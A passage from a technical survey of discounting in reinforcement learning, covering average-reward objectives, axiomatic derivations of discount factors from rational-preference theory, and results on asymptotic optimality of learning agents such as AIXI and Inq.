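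Naik and colleagues reject this option, arguing that it gives undue importance to the early part of a life that never ends, in states the agent may never see again. But early steps deserve more weight if γ is the chance that the interaction continues after each step, because the agent is more likely to reach them, or if γ expresses what the owner wants. The objection is strong when γ is only a computational device and the owner cares about the long run.

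The starting point affects the result. With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts in room A should always press left, and one that starts in room B should always press right. The first robot is also time-inconsistent, despite its geometric weights, because one step later it is in room B, where always pressing right is worth more. It would do better to press left in room A and right in room B, but a robot that has no memory and cannot tell the rooms apart cannot carry out that plan.

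Average reward also has problems when policies are approximated. Naik and colleagues say that an explicit objective guarantees a best representable policy, but an infinite set of policies may not contain one. Networks often give every action a positive probability. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each step it stays in a room and nothing after it leaves, and it cannot return. If it leaves with any fixed positive probability per step, it is certain to leave eventually, so its average reward is 0 whether that probability is 0.1 or 0.001. With γ = 0.99, the discounted values of these two policies are about 8 and 91, so a discounted learner can detect that lowering the probability is an improvement.

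*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the single-number objective to train language models to reason more briefly. It proves that a Blackwell optimal policy exists in any finite set of policies, even a restricted one. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, discounted once for every token (a word or part of a word). One model solves 80% of problems in 1,000 tokens, another solves 80% in 500, and a third solves 78% in 100. The second always scores higher than the first. It scores higher than the third only when γ⁴⁰⁰ is above 0.975, which requires γ above about 0.99994. Below that level, training would favour the third model and sacrifice accuracy for brevity, much like the length tax that Ma and colleagues found. Above it, discounting only affects the choice between equally accurate models, where it favours the one with shorter answers.

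### Maximizing the average directly

Dewanto and Gallagher also favour average reward, but they give discounting more credit. Discounted theory works whether or not the agent can return to every state, and its updates are contractions. A lower γ also makes estimates less noisy, though it adds some bias. Average-reward methods usually require the long-run average to be the same from every starting state, and the plain Bellman update without γ may not converge. Subtracting an estimate of the average at each step can restore convergence.

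However, they found that the right γ is hard to guess. In a grid-navigation task, the threshold was about 0.83, and Q-learning did best with a γ near that value. In other tasks, the threshold changed irregularly with the number of states or the size of a reward. γ can also be too close to 1 in practice. With γ = 0.999, the two options that give a reward of 1 per step in the long run have values of about 1,004 and 1,000, so a 1% error in the estimates is enough to hide the difference.

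One of their arguments for average reward relies on too strong a claim, that maximizing the average is equivalent to Blackwell optimality in a recurrent MDP, where the agent keeps returning to every state under every policy. Consider a worker who is either ready or resting. A hard job earns 2 and always requires one step of rest. A light job earns 1.5 and requires a step of rest with probability 0.5. Rest earns nothing, and the worker is then ready again. Always choosing hard jobs and always choosing light ones both average 1 per step, and both policies keep visiting both states. But a worker who starts out ready earns a discounted total of 2/(1 − γ²) from hard jobs and 1.5/((1 − γ)(1 + 0.5γ)) from light ones, and the first is larger for every γ below 1. Only the hard-job policy is Blackwell optimal, so optimality criteria stricter than average reward matter in recurrent tasks too.

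Tasks that end need separate treatment, because once the rewards stop, every policy's long-run average reward is zero. Dewanto and Gallagher link the end of each attempt to the start of the next, so that the agent faces one endless task. In two tests, average-reward Q-learning on the linked task reached the same performance as a method that maximized total reward, and did so sooner. They conclude that linking the attempts leaves the best policy unchanged, but this may not hold when attempts differ in length. If one route earns 10 in 10 steps and another earns 12 in 20, the second has the higher total. But if restarting takes one step, the first has the higher average, at 0.91 per step compared with 0.57.

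More recent work applies average reward to goals specified in a formal language, such as "visit the charging station again and again". In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) take up Naik and colleagues' argument and study goals that no finite initial sequence of events can rule out. Average reward suits these goals because it doesn't depend on any finite initial sequence either. Their method attaches a small automaton to the environment to track progress towards the goal and turns that progress into rewards. In their tests, the method reliably found optimal policies in a single uninterrupted run, including in cases where earlier methods based on discounting failed.

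The method requires an environment in which the agent can recover from its mistakes. Attaching an automaton can destroy this property if the automaton can enter a state it cannot leave, so Kazemi and colleagues design theirs to allow a way back. They cannot guarantee a way back in the environment itself. Hutter gives losing an arm as an example of an irreversible event, and an agent that has to explore in order to learn may cause such an event before it knows the consequences.

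## What axioms of rational preference imply about discounting

The discounting rules described so far all start from a formula for value. Economists have also started from axioms, which are conditions that any rational agent's preferences should arguably meet, and proved which formulas could describe such preferences. When rewards are deterministic, convincing axioms lead to a constant discount factor, which gives a designer a better reason than convenience for using one. Under uncertainty, the standard axioms let the factor vary with the state and the action.

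### Koopmans and streams without chance

The economist Tjalling Koopmans published the first such derivation in 1960. It concerns endless streams of outcomes (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) that the agent knows in advance. Rawat traces the constant factor to two of its axioms, stationarity and impatience. Write ≽ for "is at least as good as" and ≻ for "is better than". Stationarity requires, for every outcome c, that

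(c, x₁, x₂, …) ≽ (c, y₁, y₂, …) exactly when (x₁, x₂, …) ≽ (y₁, y₂, …)

If two streams have the same first outcome, removing it and moving everything else one step earlier does not change which stream the agent prefers. Impatience requires the agent to prefer receiving the better of two outcomes first: (a, b, x₃, …) ≻ (b, a, x₃, …) whenever a is better than b.

The step to a constant factor is easiest to see with streams that contain a single reward. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) considers an agent that ranks a reward of X at time t by X·d(t), where d is some list of positive weights. Suppose X at time t is exactly as good as Y at time s, so X·d(t) = Y·d(s). By stationarity, the two must still be equally good after one more step of delay, so X·d(t + 1) = Y·d(s + 1). Dividing the second equation by the first gives

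d(t + 1)/d(t) = d(s + 1)/d(s)

The ratio of consecutive weights is therefore the same at every date. If we call it γ and set d(0) = 1, then d(t) = γᵗ, and impatience makes γ less than 1. Hyperbolic weights with κ = 1 don't have a constant ratio, since their first two ratios are 1/2 and 2/3. The same paper proves that the size of an agent's departures from stationarity determines how close its weights are to some geometric function.

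This derivation assumes that a list of weights exists, which stationarity alone does not guarantee. Suppose an agent values a stream at r(x₁) + γ(x₁)·(value of the rest), so that the discount factor depends on the first outcome, x₁, and is not constant. Stationarity still holds, because if two streams begin with the same outcome, the values of their remainders are multiplied by the same positive number and increased by the same amount, which preserves their ranking. But the ranking of first outcomes can depend on what follows. For example, suppose outcome a gives 1 with a factor of 0.9, and b gives 2 with a factor of 0.5. Then b is better if the rest of the stream is worth 0 (2 versus 1), but a is better if the rest is worth 10 (10 versus 7). Koopmans excluded such cases with an additional independence axiom, under which the ranking of outcomes in some periods cannot depend on what happens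 in the others.

*Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) also needs more than an invariance axiom to reach a constant discount factor. Its basic axioms allow an agent that is not fully confident in any one discount function. Two more axioms and the requirement that an improvement in any period makes the whole stream better narrow the possibilities to exactly one constant discount factor between 0 and 1.

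### Preferences under risk

A reinforcement learning agent rarely knows its stream of rewards in advance, so it has to choose between lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proposed four axioms for such choices in the 1940s. In the axioms, L, M and N are lotteries, and pL + (1 − p)N means facing L with probability p and N otherwise.

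| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both |
| Transitivity | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N |
| Independence | L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for every p strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Continuity | If L ≽ M ≽ N, then for some p the lottery pL + (1 − p)N is exactly as good as M |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when the agent ranks all lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. To build such a function, one can give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. Another outcome then gets a utility of 0.7 if the agent likes it exactly as much as a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst.

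The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. If U represents the agent's preferences, so does a + bU for any number a and any positive b, and no other function does. Two utility functions that rank all lotteries the same way can therefore differ only in their zero point and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, and the discount factor comes from this fact.

### Where a variable factor comes from

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, applied the four axioms to agents that make a sequence of decisions. The agent has preferences over prospects, where a prospect is a pair (s, Π) that means starting in state s and following policy Π from then on. Preferences are over prospects rather than records of what happened because a record leaves out the risks that the agent took and escaped. A prospect includes the state because a policy can be better than an alternative from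 one state and worse from another. Pitis assumes that preferences between prospects do not depend on when or how the agent reached s.

Three more axioms deal with time.

- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: if two policies produce identical behaviour from a state, the agent is indifferent between them there.
- Dynamic consistency: for a given first action, the agent ranks plans for afterwards in the same way before and after taking it.
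- Horizon continuity: following Π for n steps and some other policy Ω afterwards has a utility that approaches the utility of following Π forever as n grows.

To see what follows, fix a state s and an action a. Let aΠ mean taking a first and then following Π. Before acting, the agent ranks its possible plans by U(s, aΠ). After acting, but before seeing the next state s′, it ranks them by E[U(s′, Π)]. By dynamic consistency, the two rankings are the same, and because a policy may choose at random, they also agree on lotteries over plans. The two utility functions can therefore differ only in zero point and unit, so there are numbers R(s, a) and Γ(s, a), with Γ(s, a) positive, such that

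U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a)·E[U(s′, Π)]

This is the Bellman equation for a given policy, with the change of zero point as the reward and the change of unit as the discount factor Γ. The argument doesn't relate the units for different state-action pairs, so Γ can be different for each pair. A reward three steps away is multiplied by the discount factors for the three steps before it.

The derivation does not use horizon continuity, a separate axiom that keeps the distant future from dominating. Horizon continuity rules out, for example, the undiscounted waiting problem, in which utility drops from almost 1 to 0 if the agent never collects. Bounded rewards and a constant discount factor below 1 are sufficient to satisfy all seven axioms, but a constant factor is not necessary.

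### Three paths along a cliff

Pitis shows this with a walker who follows a cliff forever along a low, middle or high path. Walking the low path forever has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The walker can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. The table gives the utility of eventually going all the way down.

| Steps on the starting path before going down | Starting on the middle path | Starting on the high path |
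|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 70 |
| 1 | 70 | 60 |
| Never goes down | 0 | 50 |

No constant discount factor γ fits these numbers. With a constant γ, if staying on a path for one more step earns R, delaying a plan worth U by one step makes it worth R + γU. Staying forever is worth L, where L = R + γL. Subtracting the two shows that each step of delay multiplies the gap between the plan's value and L by γ. On the high path the gap falls from 20 to 10, which requires γ = 0.5, but on the middle path it falls from 80 to 70, which requires γ = 0.875.

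A designer who fixed γ at 0.9 and kept the four utilities for going down would need rewards of −2 per step on the middle path and −3 on the high one. Staying there forever would then be worth −20 and −30, so the model would put the middle path ahead of the high one. This happens for every γ, since the middle path always comes out exactly 10 ahead:

[(70 − 80γ) − (60 − 70γ)]/(1 − γ) = 10

If the discount factor can vary by move, the model can match every number. Staying on the high path has a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5, while staying on the middle path has a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875. All other moves have a factor of 0.9.

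Pitis assigns these utilities without explaining them, but a risk that the walk ends early could account for them. An undiscounted walker would have the same preferences if each step on the high path had a 50% chance of ending the walk, each step on the middle path a 12.5% chance, and every other move a 10% chance. When all the discount factors are at most 1, they can represent a risk of termination that depends on the state and the action.

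### Factors above one

A single factor can also be greater than 1. Pitis changes the example so that a walker who tries to stay on the high path slips to the middle path half the time, and then goes down at once, which is worth 80. If each attempt earns 25 and has a factor of 1.2, the utility U of always trying to stay satisfies

U = 25 + 1.2·(0.5·U + 0.5·80)

and U is 182.5. Each attempt multiplies the weight of later rewards by 1.2 but succeeds only half the time, so the expected contributions shrink by a factor of 0.6 per step.

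A discount factor above 1 means that the difference between a good and a bad continuation matters more after this action than it would if the agent had started in the next state. This does not require the agent to like waiting. In later work, Pitis gives investments and other actions with compounding effects as examples.

The economists Richard Meyer (1976) and Larry Epstein (1983) derived the same recursion but concluded that the factor can never exceed 1. They assumed that the agent assigns a utility to every conceivable sequence of events and that these utilities are bounded. If a step had a factor of 1.2, putting 50 copies of it before each of two sequences whose utilities differ by 1 would increase the difference to about 9,100. With enough copies, the difference would exceed any bound.

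Pitis replies first that an agent chooses between prospects and does not need to assign a utility to each sequence of events, and second that some sequences cannot happen. A chess program has no reason to evaluate a game in which it plays the same opening pawn move again and again. The second reply works well for an action that nobody can repeat without limit, such as investing a sum that is then spent. It does not cover the slipping walker, who has a tiny but positive chance of staying up for 50 steps and collecting a discounted total of more than a million. For that example, Pitis has to rely on the first reply, and a reader who thinks an agent should be able to value anything that might happen to it can still side with Meyer and Epstein.

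### A constant factor that is right only about the best policy

A constant factor can still reproduce the best policy and its utility. Let U\* stand for the utilities that the agent can achieve by acting optimally. For any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, Pitis defines the rewards

R(s, a) = U\*(s, a) − γ·E[U\*(s′)]

and proves that the resulting "optimizing MDP" has the same optimal values and the same best policy as the agent's real preferences. Someone who watched only optimal behaviour in one environment could therefore never tell that the agent's factors varied.

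The optimizing MDP can rank suboptimal policies incorrectly. In the original cliff example with γ = 0.9, its optimal policy correctly takes a walker on the high path straight down to the low path, for a value of 70. Suppose a rockfall closes the low path. The real utilities are 50 for staying high and −2 for moving to the middle path, but the optimizing MDP assigns them −30 and −20. A walker who relied on it would therefore move to the middle path and lose 52 in real utility.

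The same problem arises without a rockfall if the agent fails to find the best policy, as most learning agents do on hard tasks. Pitis proves that with finitely many states, an agent's loss in real utility is a linear function of its losses in the optimizing MDP. But an agent can reduce its loss in the MDP and still do worse by the preferences the MDP was meant to represent.

### Temporal γ-indifference

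Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) address the question more generally in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. The reward hypothesis is computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that maximizing expected total reward can express every goal or purpose. Bowling and colleagues set out to identify exactly which preferences can be expressed this way. Their agent ranks lotteries over finite histories of transitions, each consisting of an observation and an action, and the ranking does not refer to any environment.

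The four classical axioms are enough to define a reward for each transition as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. This reward may depend on everything that has happened, so an agent might need to remember its entire history to calculate it. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest transition, requires a fifth axiom.

Let t·A mean experiencing transition t and then the lottery A. The new axiom requires that t·A be better than t·B by γ(t) times as much as A is better than B. To state this using only preferences, Bowling and colleagues compare two mixtures. For every t, A and B, the agent must be indifferent between

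- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B otherwise
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A otherwise.

"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" introduces an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. It compares two mixtures of histories A and B, where t·A means that transition t comes before A. The first mixture gives t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and B otherwise, the second gives t·B with that same probability and A otherwise, and the axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between them. Suppose A has a utility of 10, B has a utility of 4, and t earns a reward of 1 and has a discount factor γ(t) of 0.5. Then t·A is worth 1 + 5 = 6, and t·B is worth 1 + 2 = 3. The first mixture gives 6 with probability 2/3 and 4 with probability 1/3, for an average of 5.33. The second gives 3 with probability 2/3 and 10 with probability 1/3, which also averages 5.33. If γ(t) is 1, each mixture is an even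 chance, and the agent must be indifferent to which history the transition delays, even if it much prefers one of them.

Their theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a reward r(t) and a discount factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 for each transition such that the expected value of

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

ranks all lotteries over histories. Here h is any history, and the empty history has a utility of 0. To derive the formula from the axioms, let r(t) be the utility of t on its own, and let B be the empty history. The indifference then becomes u(t·h) + γ(t)·0 = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h). Bowling and colleagues have also published a version of the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

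The result covers several familiar rules. If γ(t) is the same number below 1 everywhere, discounting is geometric. A factor of 0 marks the end of an episode, because nothing after it counts towards the value of what came before. A factor of 1 everywhere gives total reward. Ranking two policies by which total is eventually larger then agrees with ranking them by average reward whenever their averages differ. Martha White had already proposed transition-dependent discounting in 2017 as a practical way to specify tasks.

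Bowling and colleagues rank one policy at least as high as another if its expected total reward is at least as large at every step after some point. This definition leaves some pairs of policies unranked, even though the agent can compare any two finite histories. For example, if one policy earns alternating runs of ones and zeros, each run twice as long as the last, its total repeatedly rises above and falls below that of a policy that earns 1/2 at every step, so the definition ranks neither policy at least as high as the other.

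The formula also suggests a way to measure a discount factor. If a transition is worth r once, it is worth r + γ(t)·r twice in a row, so

γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1

If experiencing a transition twice is worth 1.9 times as much as experiencing it once, its discount factor is 0.9. Bowling and colleagues use this relationship in an algorithm that works out rewards and discount factors from a person's preferences. The algorithm cannot handle a transition with zero reward, because the formula would divide by zero.

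### What would make the factor constant

In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) derived almost the same recursion from memorylessness, an axiom that is easier to interpret. It requires that L ≽ M exactly when τ·L ≽ τ·M, for any past τ that could lead to both. Together with the four classical axioms, it implies that each transition has a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. Bowling and colleagues present their axiom as equivalent to memorylessness when γ(t) can be any nonnegative number. However, their proof assumes that γ(t) is positive, and the equivalence fails at zero because a factor of 0 makes every continuation equally good.

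Adding up rewards without any multiplier requires a stronger axiom, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call additivity. It requires that

p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N ≽ p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K

exactly when the same holds with another past τ₂ in place of τ₁. Changing the past must preserve the order of L and M and also how much the difference between them matters compared with the difference between N and K. Since one of the two pasts may be empty, this forces every multiplier to be 1. A constant γ below 1 can then enter only as a chance that the interaction ends, so it belongs to the environment and not to the agent's preferences.

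A weaker version of the axiom, limited to pasts of equal length, would give a constant discount factor. If t₁ and t₂ are single transitions with multipliers m₁ and m₂, the difference between L and M counts m₁ times as much after t₁ and m₂ times as much after t₂. Unless the agent is indifferent between everything, the weaker axiom makes m₁ and m₂ equal, but not necessarily equal to 1. Impatience then puts their shared value below 1. A constant factor therefore has an axiomatic basis under risk as well, but it requires the agent to care equally about the future whatever it has just done. The cliff walker does not meet this requirement.

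Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also consider goals for which only the starting and final states matter, as in chess. Such goals involve no time preference, because two routes between the same states are equally good however long they take.

In January 2025, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, adapted the fifth axiom to agents that already have a constant factor γ but care about risk. Such an agent maximizes the expected value of f(G), where G is its discounted total reward and f is a utility function. Their axiom, fixed discount indifference, has the same form as Bowling and colleagues' but uses a single number α. They prove that it holds exactly when, for every amount c,

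f(γc) − f(0) = α·(f(c) − f(0))

Multiplying any total by γ must therefore multiply its utility by a constant α. A square-root utility for non-negative totals meets this condition. With γ = 0.81, a total of 100 becomes 81 and its utility falls from 10 to 9, so α is 0.9. The utility function f(c) = 1 − e^(−c) does not meet it, because the factor depends on the total. With γ = 0.9, utility is multiplied by 0.939 for a total of 1 and by 0.996 for a total of 5.

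The axiom matters for agents that keep track of their stock, the running total of past rewards that Moghimi and colleagues also use. If f passes the test and meets some technical conditions, a designer can turn the problem into ordinary reinforcement learning with the constant factor α. The reward at each step of the converted problem is the increase in f when the original reward is added to the stock. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that objectives that fail the test cannot be converted this way. Their axiom gives no reason to choose a constant γ, because the totals the agent compares already include it.

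### How convincing the axioms are

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) questions the completeness axiom, drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that may have no common measure, such as happiness and justice. Having no preference between two options differs from being indifferent, because an indifferent person would switch for any small bonus. The objection also applies to time. An owner may have no settled view about how much a benefit in a thousand years should count against one today, but completeness requires a definite answer and therefore definite discount factors.

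The continuity axiom rules out absolute priorities. A delivery company violates it if it would refuse any increase in the risk of a death, however small, for any improvement in speed. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for lexicographic MDPs, in which a lower-priority reward matters only when higher-priority ones are tied.

#### Independence and randomness

Independence is harder to accept for goals that include a limit on risk. Suppose an agent must keep its chance of crashing at or below 1%. A fast plan earns 10 with a 2% risk of crashing, and a slow plan earns 5 with no risk, so the agent chooses the slow one. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent carries out its chosen plan or stays safely at home. The fast plan's overall risk falls to 1%, so the agent switches to it. Independence forbids this switch. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with limits on expected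 totals can violate continuity too. Abel and colleagues also cite the Allais paradox, a pair of choices in which many people violate independence because they value certainty.

The derivation of Γ, the discount factor for each state and action, requires the independence axiom because it relies on the uniqueness of expected utility. An agent that violates the axiom may still treat early and late rewards differently, but its preferences need not determine Γ.

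A common practice in reinforcement learning also seems to violate the independence axiom. Algorithms such as SAC add a bonus for choosing actions at random, with the randomness measured by entropy. If two actions are each worth 10, independence requires that a random choice between them also be worth 10, but the bonus makes it worth more. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) proposes applying independence only to randomness in the environment. Randomness in the agent's own choices follows different axioms, because the agent would lose its ability to choose if an outside lottery decided for it.

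The most important of these is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires that the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depend only on the difference between their values, whatever other actions are available. A second part makes the probability of an action depend only on how much value the agent would lose without that action. With at least three actions, and the requirement that better actions be more likely, Pitis proves that the probability of an action must be proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is its value and β is a positive constant. The value of a state is then

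V(s) = (1/β)·log Σ e^(βQ(s, a)), with Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ(s, a)·E[V(s′)]

The discount factor still depends on the state and the action after this change, so the earlier result about discounting still holds. The new axiom is doubtful when actions are near-duplicates. Under it, a language model choosing among ten paraphrases of one answer and one different answer, all of equal value, gives the paraphrases a combined probability of about 91%.

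Factors above 1 are a bigger problem for such an agent, because it chooses every action with some probability. Pitis's example has one state and two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 10 with a factor of 0.5, so always choosing it is worth 20. The risky action gives a reward of −25 with a factor of 2. Choosing it once and then playing safe is worth −25 + 2·20 = 15, so avoiding it is better. With β = 1, the random agent chooses the risky action about 0.7% of the time, and the state is worth 20.01. If β is below about 0.382, the agent chooses the risky action so often that the equation has no finite solution.

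Pitis resolves this with an axiom called horizon continuity. Under a mild technical condition, it guarantees a solution for every β when there are finitely many states. It does so by excluding the example, because an agent that always chose the risky action would double the weight of the future at each step, so what it did after step n would matter more as n grew. The axiom rules out such preferences even though the best policy never uses the risky action.

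#### Dynamic consistency

Agents that restart hyperbolic weights at each step violate dynamic consistency, as the theorem on consistent weights implies. The axiom rules out the preference reversal but doesn't determine which of the two rankings the agent should have kept. Pitis's version of the axiom is fairly weak, since it requires agreement only until the agent sees the next state.

*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead compares plans state by state. If the agent would rank one plan at least as high as another in every state that might come next, it must also rank the first plan at least as high now. This consistency condition still allows preferences to depend on a summary of the past, which the agent updates at each step.

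#### History and the clock

Independence from history is therefore a separate assumption, and ordinary goals can violate it. Suppose a robot visits two rooms and must press a different button in the second than in the first. Its preference between left and right in the second room reverses depending on which button it pressed earlier. Multiplying by a positive factor cannot reverse a preference, so no reward and discount factor defined on single transitions can express this goal. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their fifth axiom.

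The usual remedy is to include the relevant part of the past in the state. Pitis gives a general construction that treats two histories as the same state only if they end in the same original state and lead to the same preferences about the future. The axioms then apply to the new states, although a problem with finitely many original states may need infinitely many new ones.

Discount functions that depend on the date also need this remedy. The quadratic agent prefers $100 at step 10 to $110 at step 11, but it has the opposite preference if 30 more uneventful steps come before both. This pair of preferences violates memorylessness. If the agent's observations do not show the date, an uneventful transition looks the same at step 10 and at step 40, but it would need a discount factor of 0.83 at step 10 and 0.95 at step 40.

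If every observation includes a clock reading k, these are two different transitions and can have different factors. Setting γ(t) = k/(k + 2) recovers quadratic discounting, because the factors from step 1 to step k − 1 multiply to 2/(k(k + 1)). Any discount function that gives dates positive, never-increasing weights fits Bowling and colleagues' axioms in the same way. If some weights increase, the corresponding factors exceed 1, which Pitis's framework allows but Bowling and colleagues' theorem does not. An agent that restarts hyperbolic weights at every step does not fit the axioms even with a clock, because it still changes its ranking of the same dated rewards.

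## How discounting limits what a learning agent can achieve

An agent can satisfy all of these axioms and still know nothing about its environment. It then has to learn by acting, and each step it spends exploring gives up reward it could have earned by using what it already knew. The discount function determines how much that lost reward weighs against the later reward that exploring may bring. It also affects whether anyone can prove that the agent will eventually act well.

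In the strongest results, the true environment can be any computable one, meaning any whose probabilities a program can calculate. No agent can act perfectly from the start in all of these environments, so the question is whether an agent eventually will.

### Three meanings of "eventually optimal"

Let h be the agent's history. V\*(h) is the highest value any policy could achieve after h in the true environment, and V(h) is the value of the agent's own policy. The gap V\*(h) − V(h) is what the agent loses by not knowing its environment. Asymptotic optimality requires this gap to vanish in every environment of the class. It has three main versions.

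| Notion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Strong asymptotic optimality | With probability 1, the gap tends to zero |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | With probability 1, the average gap over the first n steps tends to zero as n grows |
| Optimality in mean | The expected gap at step t tends to zero as t grows |

Strong optimality implies both of the others. A bandit with one arm that always gives reward 1 and one that always gives reward 0 shows how they differ under a constant discount factor γ. An agent that pulls the bad arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has pulled it just 20 times by step one million, so it is weakly optimal. But its gap is at least 1 − γ before each of those pulls, and the pulls never stop, so it is neither strongly optimal nor optimal in mean.

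Another agent tosses a weighted coin at each step 2^j (2, 4, 8 and so on) and, with probability 1/j, pulls the bad arm until step 2^(j + 1). The probability that it is pulling the bad arm at a given step tends to zero, so it is optimal in mean. But the probabilities 1/j add up to infinity, so the agent is certain to pull the bad arm for infinitely many of these stretches. At the end of each one, it has pulled the bad arm in at least half of its steps so far, so it is not weakly optimal.

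All three definitions divide values by the remaining weight Γₜ, because otherwise every gap would shrink along with the weights and every agent would satisfy them.

### What Lattimore and Hutter proved

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter proved four results for the class of all deterministic computable environments, where the same actions always lead to the same observations and rewards.

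- With a computable discount function, no policy is strongly optimal.
- No computable policy is weakly optimal, whatever the discount function.
- With the quadratic weights 1/(k(k + 1)), no policy at all is weakly optimal.
- With a constant discount factor, a weakly optimal policy exists, although no program can compute it.

Leike stresses that the negative results hold only for deterministic policies, a restriction that turns out to matter a good deal.

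The result about computable policies has a short proof, similar to the argument that no program can compute AIXI's policy. The environment runs the agent's own program and gives a reward of 1 only for actions that the program does not choose, so the agent never receives any reward. Lattimore and Hutter do not find this very worrying, since such an environment is about as complex as the agent and is designed to work against it. They concede that another learning agent might also work against the agent in this way.

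The argument for strong optimality uses an environment with two actions, "up" and "down". Up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 0, so the best policy is to press up forever. Suppose an agent keeps returning to down for stretches that hold a quarter of its remaining discount weight, which takes 29 steps when γ = 0.99. At the start of each stretch, its value is at most 3/8, which is at least 1/8 below the optimal value of 1/2. After some step T, a strongly optimal agent never again presses down for that long.

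A second environment is identical to the original until T. After T, pressing down for one full stretch unlocks a reward of 1 for every later press of down. The agent never completes such a stretch, so it cannot tell the two environments apart and keeps earning at most 1/2. Pressing down from the current step on would be worth at least 3/4, so the agent stays at least 1/4 short of the best value.

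### Why the horizon must grow more slowly than age

A weakly optimal agent may keep testing the action "down" forever, provided the tests take up a vanishing share of its time. This is possible with a constant discount factor because a test that takes 29 steps at step 100 still takes 29 steps at step one million. Under quadratic discounting, the horizon equals the agent's age, so a test that covers half of the remaining weight lasts from step 1,000 to step 2,000, or from step one million to step two million.

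To show that this loses too much reward, Lattimore and Hutter set the reward for down to 1/4 instead of 0. During the first half of such a test, the agent's value is more than 1/16 below the best. That half makes up a quarter of the agent's steps up to the end of the test, so the average gap at that point is at least 1/64. A weakly optimal agent must therefore stop making tests of this length at some point. If one more test would have led to a reward of 1, the agent never finds it. Pressing down throughout would then be worth at least 5/8, compared with at most 1/2 for the agent, so the gap is at least 1/8 at every later step.

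The weakly optimal agent for a constant discount factor goes through a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts as if the first one consistent with its history were the true one. At each step n, it also has a probability of 1/n of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about ln n steps. By step one million, it will have spent only about 95 steps on these bursts on average. But the bursts slowly grow longer than any fixed horizon, so if the agent's model is badly wrong about the reward it could get, some burst will eventually happen to follow the better policy for long enough to reveal the error.

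This can take a very long time. With γ = 0.9, the first 22 steps carry about 90% of the discount weight. The bursts only reach that length around step 3.6 billion, and with two actions available, a burst has about a one in four million chance of starting with a particular sequence of 22 actions.

Later work found the boundary between the two cases. Leike cites a theorem from Lattimore's 2013 thesis that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal in all computable environments unless the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. This rules out such a policy under power discounting as well as in the quadratic case. If the horizon does grow more slowly than age, an agent called BayesExp is weakly optimal, even in environments that involve chance. It normally maximizes expected reward under its beliefs, but when it expects to learn more than a threshold that falls over time, it spends a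 whole effective horizon gathering information.

Bounding total reward instead of discounting does not avoid the problem. Lattimore and Hutter remark that their negative results still hold in that setting, but their positive result does not.

### Agents that choose at random

The up-and-down argument is weaker against an agent that makes random choices, because the value of its policy is an average over what it might do next. Suppose the agent presses down at step t with probability 1/ln t, independently each time, until it finds something better than 1/2. Even in the middle of a long run of downs, it will probably press up next, so its value stays close to 1/2 and the gap tends to zero. But runs of 29 downs keep occurring, because the probabilities 1/(ln t)²⁹ sum to infinity, so the agent is certain to unlock the hidden reward and can press down from then on.

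With quadratic discount weights, the run would have to be as long as the agent's age, and runs that long soon stop occurring. Even with a constant discount factor, exploring on a fixed schedule fails in harder environments, where opportunities to learn may come up too rarely to coincide with the scheduled exploration.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent, Inq, whose exploration depends on what it expects to learn. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length, which are plans that would change its beliefs as much as possible. It takes the next action of an m-step expedition with probability at most 1/(m²(m + 1)), and this probability falls to zero as the expected information gain does. Inq decides at every step whether to continue. If it committed to long expeditions, its value would drop every time one began.

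Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq is strongly optimal in every computable environment, including stochastic ones, if its horizon is bounded. Its starting beliefs have finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn and its exploration dies out on its own. The impossibility of strong optimality therefore applies only to deterministic agents. A constant discount factor gives a bounded horizon, but the result does not cover growing horizons.

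### Why a Bayes-optimal agent gives up

AIXI has no separate rule for exploring. It explores only when doing so raises its expected reward under its mixture of environments. Hutter conjectured that this would make AIXI weakly optimal, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI can stop exploring permanently.

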